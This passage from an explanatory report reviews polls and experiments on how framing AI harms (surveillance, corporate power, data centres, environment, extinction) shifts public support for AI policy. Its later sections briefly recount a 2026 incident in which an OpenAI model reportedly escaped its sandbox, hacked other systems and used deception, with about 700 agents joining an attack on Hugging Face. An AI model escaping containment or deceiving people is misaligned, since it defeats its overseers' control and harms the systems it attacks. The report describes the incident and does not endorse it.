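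The parties differed less on surveillance than on almost any other issue. Democratic officials were significantly more supportive than Republicans of 13 of the 15 policies, including retraining and rules for safe AI systems. The two exceptions were privacy rules and the face-recognition ban. Each official saw only five of the policies, so the study could have missed a modest gap between the parties. Even so, this is a reason to think that data rules could attract votes from both parties, at least among local politicians and before 2024.

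### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's models brought the surveillance frame into national news. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant the military broader access or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its two conditions, and by early March the Pentagon had formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

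Several organisations, most with views on technology policy, polled the public about the dispute. ITIF (2026) found that 67% of Americans thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used even when the government disagrees. Support fell to 53% when the alternative was full military access, with 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favouring limits. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security, but Republicans leaned slightly the other way, 44% to 39%.

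Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in March. EMI (2026), a research firm, found overall support evenly divided. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the highest figure, but the group campaigns for such limits. Limits on these uses of AI attract much more support than Anthropic itself does.

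The remedies in these polls are specific. In the ITIF poll, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, but 70% agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a court warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Some people evidently object more to the lack of a warrant than to the monitoring itself. In a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, 37% of voters wanted to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only with restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37% did not want to renew it at all.

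Nobody in the dispute proposed to stop building AI. People who sided with Anthropic did so because it would refuse to sell its models for certain purposes. But Anthropic is also one of the companies racing to develop the most capable models, which puts it among those to blame under the extinction framing.

### The missing test on a pause

No experiment appears to have measured whether a message about surveillance changes support for a pause in AI development. The polls on the Anthropic dispute did not randomise what people read, and Kugler's and Nikolova's studies included no questions about AI development.

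The closest evidence is an experiment in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), which showed 1,039 American employees one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. One version added that companies can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff, such as call recordings and screen captures. That version therefore combined surveillance with the fear of replacement.

Workers who saw that version were less willing to share what they knew with their employers, with an index of unwillingness rising by 35%. The share who strongly disagreed that employers should own recordings of their work rose from about 6% to about 11%. They were also 10% more likely than the control group to accept a pay cut in exchange for a rule against monitoring or storing data about individual work, but only 3% more likely to accept one for a rule against using AI to automate core parts of their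 jobs. The message seems to have increased support for limits on monitoring more than support for limits on AI.

Cullen and colleagues then described three policies to the workers who had seen the monitoring video. Although these workers had just learned that monitoring could help replace them, about 70% liked a policy that would let each worker decide whether to sell her own data for AI training. It was more popular than either a ban on using work data or a plan for workers to control the data jointly. The control group didn't see these descriptions, so the video may not be the reason for the preference. Cullen and colleagues argue that the policy could backfire, because if one worker's data can substitute for another's, an employer can buy from whoever will sell, and everyone else loses bargaining power.

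Under the weighting model, a surveillance message might do little to increase support for a pause. Suppose a voter rates a warrant rule +2 on surveillance, because it would prevent it, and rates a pause 0, because it would leave every existing camera in place. A message that raises the weight of surveillance from 0.1 to 0.4 improves her attitude to the warrant rule by 0.6 and leaves her attitude to a pause unchanged. A campaigner for a pause would also have to raise its rating on surveillance. He could argue that watching a whole population has always required too many watchers, and that more capable AI removes that limit. An opponent could reply that a pause would let China get ahead in AI, which someone who fears a surveillance state might find especially persuasive.

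## Blaming capitalism and the companies

People who blame capitalism for AI's harms think that layoffs, surveillance and the race to build more powerful systems all happen because a few companies own the technology and run it for profit. In their view, restricting one use of AI at a time leaves that cause in place. If a city bans police face recognition, the supplier can still sell its software to shops or another city, and its investors expect it to. They conclude that people must either change who owns AI or keep AI out.

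### From ownership to harm to capture

The anti-capitalist argument starts with how few companies dominate the market. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a 2025 analysis of what AI executives write about society, puts five companies' combined 2025 share of the market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at 86%, with Microsoft at 39%, Amazon at 19%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 9% and Anthropic at 4%. It is more debatable whether profit drives all five. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to returns. Anti-capitalists reply that a company that needs billions of dollars from investors has to offer them a return, regardless of its charter.

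The next claim is that this ownership leads to harm. An employer who could replace a clerk with cheaper software is under pressure to do it, because a competitor who does can undercut her. An AI company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Nobody needs to be malicious, so replacing the executives would change little. New Socialist's *Is automation really such a threat?* applies this reasoning to automation and attributes the threat to the economic system. A machine that halves the work could let everyone work fewer hours, but an owner who answers to shareholders is more likely to lay off half the staff.

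The last step in the argument is that owners who keep their money and influence will capture any safety rules. Regulatory capture happens when officials who are supposed to control an industry come to serve it. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe something close to this in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). They recount that in December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Congress had almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop such state regulation. The companies' allies also spend heavily on elections. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a political fund called Leading the Future started with $140 million to support pro-AI candidates, including a reported $50 million from the investor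 Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

This step is the weakest. The examples show companies and their allies fighting rules, which they would have less reason to do if they expected to control those rules. Private ownership doesn't always defeat regulation. Private companies build and fly nearly all American airliners, and flying became very safe under government rules. But the regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed, killing 346 people. Occasional capture is a reason for strengthening the regulator at least as much as for changing who owns the companies. A government too weak to enforce a safety law is also unlikely to be strong enough to take over the companies.

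Some people are suspicious of regulators too. In focus groups from July and August 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some liberals worried that companies would flout new rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy. Yet both groups were receptive to specific rules, such as government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

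### Four remedies, and what is wrong with them

| Remedy | What would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | A government owns the models and data centres, or a share in the companies | Governments can misuse AI and race each other |
| Breaking up firms | Several smaller companies replace each large one | More competitors may mean more haste |
| Worker control | Staff decide what AI their employer builds or adopts | Staff may profit from AI, and outsiders get no vote |
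| Refusal | People, unions or towns decline to use or host AI | Everyone else can carry on |

The strongest objection to public ownership is that state-owned AI could be just as dangerous. If engineers don't know how to control a very capable system, working for a ministry instead of a company won't help. Soviet industry was state-owned, and it still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and the Chernobyl reactor. People who fear surveillance have another reason to object, because a government that already runs the police and holds the tax records would also own the best AI.

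Supporters of public ownership can answer that they want democratic control, which the Soviet Union never had. They can also point out that a public laboratory doesn't need customers, so a government could stop its work without bankrupting anyone. Stopping would help only if foreign laboratories stopped too, but the same is true of a pause by companies.

Breaking up firms fits badly with the rest of the argument. If competition pushes companies into causing harm, more competitors won't help. The remedy makes more sense to people who like markets and think the AI market has too few companies.

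Anti-capitalists also disagree about whether they want AI at all. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) discusses "post-work" writers, who hope to overcome paid work and create a post-capitalist society. Someone with that hope could welcome rapid automation under different owners, while the organisers of the AI Resist List want people to resist AI now. So blaming capitalism doesn't settle whether to support a pause, which would slow the race but leave the current owners with everything they have built.

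### The same companies, attacked from the right

Politicians on the left and right can sound very similar when they talk about corporate power. Brookings quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who sees "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent", and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, who thinks big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy".

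Both complaints are about the companies, not capitalism. Warren, who calls herself a capitalist, goes on to accuse them of crushing competition, hurting small businesses and stifling innovation, which a better market could fix. Hawley objects to how much power a handful of companies have. An anti-capitalist would expect fifty AI companies to do much the same damage as five, because they would be under the same pressure to make money.

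Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, is closer to the anti-capitalist account. He has called for a national moratorium on building data centres and wants the gains from AI to go to workers as well as the rich. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also attacks technology billionaires, but he presents them as enemies of the nation and of humanity who want to remake human beings with machines. Both men could support the same moratorium, but they would probably disagree over a law that gave the public ownership of AI companies.

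Sanders and Schneier argue that Trump's AI order serves economic elites at the expense of consumers, even though his right-wing populist movement claims to oppose those elites. They also argue that local fights over data centres could eventually divide his supporters.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Many critics of the companies also distrust the extinction account. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that promises of miracles from AI and warnings of doom are both hype that exaggerates what the products can do and draws attention away from the harm companies are causing now. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly charge that such warnings are advertising. A related worry is that the largest companies could shape the rules meant to prevent future catastrophes, and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford to comply.

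One reply is that a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. A locksmith gains from talk of burglary whether or not burglary is common. Many of the people warning of extinction also have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superhuman AI, and Coxon gave up his job. The industry's political spending supports this reply too, since the backers of Leading the Future are funding candidates friendly to the industry, not warnings.

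The claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous has also become harder to defend. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and used deception. The second round of the Engagious tests includes this incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face. Critics can still make a narrower argument, that company heads who talk about future catastrophes may get easier questions about their present business, and that legislators who rely on them for advice may write rules that suit them.

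The Engagious groups also offer evidence on whether warnings from company heads persuade people. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the researchers replaced the three men with the story of the escaped model, and respondents stopped seeing the future risks as fearmongering. Other parts of the script changed too, and the groups were small, but quoting AI executives probably does little to help campaigners reach conservatives.

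### What blaming the rich does to opinion

The most relevant experiment, Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), predates ChatGPT. It tested how people's views on redistribution respond to news that automation threatens their jobs. As people felt more vulnerable, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. But support for several redistributive policies rose when people also read rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. According to IFOW's *Automation and the future of work*, this rhetoric argued that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. The effects were strongest among more educated people.

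Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech may have had so little effect because it mostly described lost jobs and lower wages, whereas Jeffrey's text made unfairness the main point. Magistro and colleagues' results make that explanation less certain, because the group that thought a firm's automation least fair wanted no more government action than the others. Perhaps people have to blame a class of people who benefit, and not just dislike one firm's choice, before they change their minds about policy. An experiment could test this by varying who is blamed while keeping the job losses the same.

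No published experiment from 2026 appears to have done that for AI policy. The closest is a set of message tests in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Blue Rose, a Democratic polling firm, tested more than 1,000 social media videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and measured how much each raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI raised that support more than videos on any other topic.

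In one example video, corporations plan to use AI to "fire everyone, keep all the profits". The video promises a guaranteed job, protected income of up to $250,000, healthcare and housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. None of these policies would slow AI down. A viewer convinced by the video might vote for a Democrat and want AI companies to earn more so that there is more to tax.

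ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the Blue Rose work as a Democratic messaging document, citing its stated interest in what "increases support for Democrats". That description fits the video tests and is a reason not to read them as evidence about AI policy. ITIF also has an interest, since it argues against heavy regulation of technology.

Other populist messages also make milder demands than their criticism of billionaires suggests. Salon (2026) quotes one that calls for strong federal regulation, but not a change of ownership, so that AI benefits everyone, "not just tech billionaires who own AI companies". Blaming billionaires doesn't guarantee that a message will be persuasive either. The Nation (2026) describes tests, not about AI, in which a message accusing billionaires of dividing people did far worse than populist messages about everyday costs.

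### Distrust of companies is not opposition to capitalism

Most surveys that seem to show anti-capitalist feeling about AI measure distrust of companies or a wish to tax them. Four of the questions in the table come from Blue Rose's report. The fifth comes from another Blue Rose poll, which asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a Democratic policy adviser, published the poll and describes it in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*.

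| Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is America rigged for the elite or mostly fair? | 64% rigged, 26% fair | Distrust of elites |
| Do you trust leaders who say AI's economic gains will benefit everyone? | 36% do, 56% don't | Distrust of elites |
| Should technology companies make unlimited profits from AI? | 55% no, 24% yes | Limits on profit |
| Who should pay to protect workers from AI? | 49% companies that profit most from AI, 27% people with over $50 million | Taxation |
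| Who should own the robots and AI? | The largest group says every citizen, equally | Ownership |

The question about profits combines two ideas, because its "no" answer both limited profits and made companies financially responsible for the jobs that AI eliminates. People who wanted compensation for workers but no cap on profits had no answer that matched their view. Still, blame for the companies divides voters less by party than general resentment of the elite does. Among Kamala Harris voters, 88% called America rigged, compared with 41% of Trump voters, a gap of 47 points. Limiting AI profits had the support of 64% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters, a gap of 18 points.

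Only the last question is about ownership, and its premise is far from present conditions. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than others to favour private ownership, but even they preferred sharing. Ramamurti calls this "a bit of a socialist streak". However, an equal share for every citizen could also mean giving everyone stock, which would make them all owners of capital. Blue Rose interprets its other polls as showing that voters want protection and a level playing field but do not want the government to run the industry.

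Distrust of companies may not make people want more regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulating it, but that trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. The analysis considered several attitudes at once, which could hide an effect. If distrust of companies makes people see AI as riskier, comparing people with the same view of the risk leaves out part of the effect of distrust on support.

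Seismic's MaxDiff test, which included inequality as a theme, can't settle the question, because it only ranked messages.

### Data centres

A person who rejects AI has few ways to act on that view, and refusing to use a chatbot has no visible effect. But a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, which a town council can refuse. Brookings calls data centres a proxy for people's feelings about AI itself, and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers".

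Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, and that there are 843 opposition groups in 49 states.

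Estimates of the value of data center projects cancelled in the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations after local opposition at about $130 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by Relae of 16 projects worth $64 billion. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so any dollar total involves guesswork. Data Center Watch counts delays as well as cancellations, and delays may last only a few months. Every source still shows opposition well above its 2025 level.

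Voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The approved measures included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results probably overstate hostility to data centres elsewhere.

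A national sample gives a more modest picture. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area (31% strongly), 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. It also found that 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

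It is hard to tell how much of this opposition is about AI, let alone capitalism. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. Someone worried about her power bill might accept a data centre that paid for its own power station, while someone who rejects AI would not. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports Trump's view that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". According to Sanders and Schneier, many of his own supporters are among the opponents.

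Some of the restrictions are also closer to regulation than to rejection. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that adopt moratoriums before anyone proposes a project, to give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Developers may then build under those rules or build elsewhere. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year despite the cancellations, so local refusals may be raising the cost of AI more than slowing its development.

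### Environmental messages

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts about AI and energy. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total demand could match that of a country like the Netherlands or Argentina. In each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other cited the news.

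Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive texts raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4, and the choice of messenger made little difference.

Policy views changed much less. On a similar scale, the negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from a control average of about 42. The test looked only for the predicted increase, and a standard test for a change in either direction would put the result just outside the usual 5% threshold. The positive texts lowered support for this regulation by 4.2 points, which chance could explain, but raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. The larger effect isn't surprising, because the subsidy closely matched the topic of the positive texts.

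The negative texts also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, although they mentioned only energy and emissions. The positive texts had no such effect. Opposition that starts with electricity may therefore spread to AI itself, which would help explain why local fights over data centres so easily grow into opposition to the technology. Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask about data centres, a pause or a ban, and they didn't check whether the effects lasted. Their texts mention ChatGPT and Google without accusing anyone. Researchers could measure the added effect of blaming the companies by including a sentence about who profits from the electricity use in half of the negative texts.

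## What happens when people hear several frames

Someone who follows the news may hear about AI layoffs, face recognition, a new data centre and the risk of human extinction in the same week. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment suggests that worry about one harm can increase worry about another, since texts that mentioned only AI's energy use also made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Many critics of the extinction account expect the opposite, that fear of a future catastrophe draws concern away from AI's present victims. If this "distraction hypothesis" is right, every warning about extinction reduces support for, say, the campaign against biased hiring software.

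### The argument for distraction

Critics have mostly made this case in editorials, blog posts and interviews. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns several versions into a formal argument, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The argument's premises are that talk of extinction has the four effects in the table, and that anything with those effects distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

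| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AI attracts more hype and investment | Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the money and the fear |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominated debates about tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down |
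| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator in 2024 |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks |

The reply about ChatGPT is good, because a popular product would attract investors and alarm scientists at the same time. The Google example is weaker, since a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. In California, a bill on catastrophic risk did not stop legislators from passing others on deepfakes. But Governor Gavin Newsom partly justified vetoing the catastrophic-risk bill by saying that its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones, which is close to the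 distraction argument.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention can grow. They cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose while extinction was in the headlines, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. But interest in present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator who can adopt only one kind of rule has to choose. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so the paper's verdict that the argument is "largely unsupported" comes partly from one side of the dispute.

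All four claimed effects concern investors, executives and politicians. Critics often also assume that an ordinary reader who worries more about extinction will worry less about bias or fake news. In the weighting model, this means that the weights must add up to one.

### Three experiments on ordinary readers

Hoes and Gilardi tested that assumption three times in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 came from Prolific, in samples balanced by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and lead texts in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the messages about extinction, present harms and benefits would differ in content but not in tone.

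In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various problems, or how capable it was of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each problem was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with a control group that read nothing.

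| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. The February increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 predictions they tested across the three experiments, but the later increases did not.

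Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction hypothesis. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.5% before the correction and 5.1% after it, just over the usual 5% threshold. In June the same question gave a small rise. The probability reported for the June result implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect then probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which makes a general fall of 0.42 unlikely. The June measure was also better because participants rated every statement in each category, whereas in May they rated only one, chosen at random.

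However, everyone in the June experiment was American, while half the people in May were British, so the June result can't rule out a fall confined to Britain. The May readers may also have found present harms, such as biased hiring systems, less serious in comparison with the end of humanity. That would explain why the rated impact of present harms fell while their rated likelihood rose, but the rise in likelihood was not significant after correction and may not be real.

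The strongest evidence for distraction depends on the impact question, which also may not measure what it was meant to. Participants in June rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits, but anyone who took the question literally should have rated human extinction far above misinformation. Perhaps people rated extinction lower because they didn't believe it would happen, or perhaps most answers were already near the top of the scale.

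Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups in a factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. A person's view of one present harm therefore predicts their view of another better than it predicts their view of extinction. This helps explain how a message could change one set of worries without changing the other.

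The experiments show how an extinction message affects concern about present harms, but no participant read about extinction and present harms together, as newspaper readers do. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they asked about support for AI policies. The article reports those results only in its appendix and bases its conclusion on the ratings alone. Those answers matter more to a campaigner than the ratings, because people could keep all their old concerns and still prefer a different law.

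Survey respondents can raise every rating at once, but lawmakers, funders and newsrooms have to divide limited time and money. A committee with ten days for hearings has to choose which harms to cover, and a foundation that spends its whole budget on preventing extinction can't also help people misidentified by face-recognition systems. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament. The AI Act that the European Union adopted the following year still dealt largely with present uses, such as hiring and policing, but we can't tell from one law what lawmakers would have done without such warnings. Researchers could learn more by comparing the number of hearings, grants and news stories about present harms in places where extinction became a prominent issue and places where it did not.

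### Rating a worry and ranking it

People who have to compare AI with other problems do treat concerns as rivals. Soon after the 2023 CAIS statement on AI, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with it and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The largest group, 36%, said other problems were more important. One person wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and many mentioned climate change.

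Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet, including one person whose phone assistant couldn't reliably take dictation. Smaller groups said that people would always control AI (9%), that it would bring benefits (9%) or that it could not do such harm (5%). Some people gave more than one reason. In line with the surveillance account, one person thought that governments using AI on their own citizens were much more dangerous than a rogue machine.

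The statement probably encouraged the most common objection by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who thought nuclear war was worse had a reason to disagree, even if AI worried them a great deal. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. Among people who disagreed, 43% of the younger ones and 28% of the older ones mentioned other priorities. The sample was small and did not represent the whole country, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey designed to represent the public, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

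The Seismic Foundation's message test made people choose between worries about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

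The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people call a message the least compelling from the number of times they call it the most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message here appeared about 3,500 times, so one chosen as the best 1,400 times and as the worst 400 times would score about +0.29. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages average out to zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all of them would persuade people.

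Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children, which also had the most similar scores within a theme. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons. Each theme's average comes from only three messages, so small details of wording could affect it. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

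The ranking can help someone choose one sentence for a leaflet but, like any MaxDiff result, it doesn't measure whether a message changes opinions. The top-ranked messages about jobs may only put into words what most people already believe. A message about extinction might rank low because most people find it far-fetched, but still persuade the minority who had never thought about it.

Randomised experiments suggest that this can happen. Battiston and colleagues' speech about lost jobs changed few policy views, while the frightening article in the Oxford dissertation raised support for a pause. The two experiments asked about different policies, so they don't prove that Seismic's ranking is in reverse order, but they are a good reason not to read it as a ranking of effects. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar doubt about the jobs frame, which won in their own study. People in their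 focus groups cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners themselves, and a footnote in their paper describes the AI safety community as people who took action because of early warnings of mortal danger. Their result goes against the message that persuaded them, so it is more credible than a test in which a group's own slogan performs best. But it also supports the strategy their paper recommends.

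### A British trial with a different winner

Another test, in March 2026, suggests that the top message in such a ranking depends on which messages are tested. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 adults in Britain. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which carries an article by the organisation, reports that arguments about the environment increased people's willingness to act the most. Jobs ranked much lower, although people mention job losses most often when nobody prompts them, and extinction came last. Seismic hadn't tested any environmental messages, so it couldn't compare them with messages about jobs.

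The post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from the trial's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably compares the arguments with each other rather than showing what share of people would act. A wide gap on such an index could come from a small difference in what people said they would do. If each participant read one argument and a control group of the same size read nothing, there were fewer than 300 people per group. The margin of error on the difference between two groups' petition-signing rates would then be about 7 points, enough to make the middle of the ranking uncertain.

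More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a petition for AI regulation, the one real action it measured. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This is a correlation, but it may help explain the order. People can object to a data centre's planning application and blame its owner for a neighbour's higher electricity bill, but the 2023 statement on extinction named nobody for its readers to be angry with.

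The post also compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, a group seeking a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is loose, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the residents were opposing something near their homes. Still, 300 people is a small turnout for a cause meant to protect everyone.

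Social Change Lab has a stake in the question too. Its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says the research is meant to give AI safety campaigners evidence they can use immediately. As with Seismic, the extinction frame's poor result is probably not what many of those campaigners hoped for.

These rankings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. Suppose a voter rates her concern about jobs at 8 out of 10, privacy at 7 and extinction at 3. After she reads about extinction, that rating rises to 5 and the others don't change. Her total concern about AI has grown, but if a pollster asks her to pick the least compelling message, she will still pick extinction. Her worries compete only when she has to choose among them, and elections and limited legislative time often force such choices.

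### Present harms first

The research firm Engagious tried to use the popular worries about AI to introduce the unpopular one, future catastrophe. On four evenings in July and August 2026, it ran dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked best began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, the possibility of future catastrophes, and finally a list of government rules.

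In the second round, that story replaced the warnings from company heads, which had worked on liberals but not on conservatives. Both groups reacted strongly to the story. Most participants had never heard of it, and Engagious reports that many were horrified. The real event involved more than a single model escaping its container. Investigators from two organisations that study AI risks estimated that about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

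The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover look like fantasy and confuse serious debate. But the films seem to have helped in these groups, perhaps because people heard about a real case first and could then use the stories to imagine what might follow.

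The popular complaint that AI makes people stupid did not persuade people who used AI, because they didn't think it was making them stupid. They did worry about its effect on children's education. The researchers replaced this argument with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which worked much better, especially with liberals. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. The voter in the weighting model's worked example also came to support a pause when it bound China.

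The researchers also played an optimistic script of the kind the industry might use, and it did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the energy problem it was creating, and they didn't accept that it was an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But when the same people write both sides of a test, they can easily write one side better. Engagious's account of the optimistic script mentions no argument about competition with China, though some of the conservative men responded with that argument unprompted. An AI company paying for its own research would probably find a stronger message.

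Engagious's summary doesn't identify the sponsor or give the number of people in the groups. Readers therefore can't judge what the client hoped to find or whether it has held back less convenient results, and they can't tell whether "conservatives" means eighty people or a dozen. The summary's main conclusion is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the client probably wanted such guardrails, but that is a guess.

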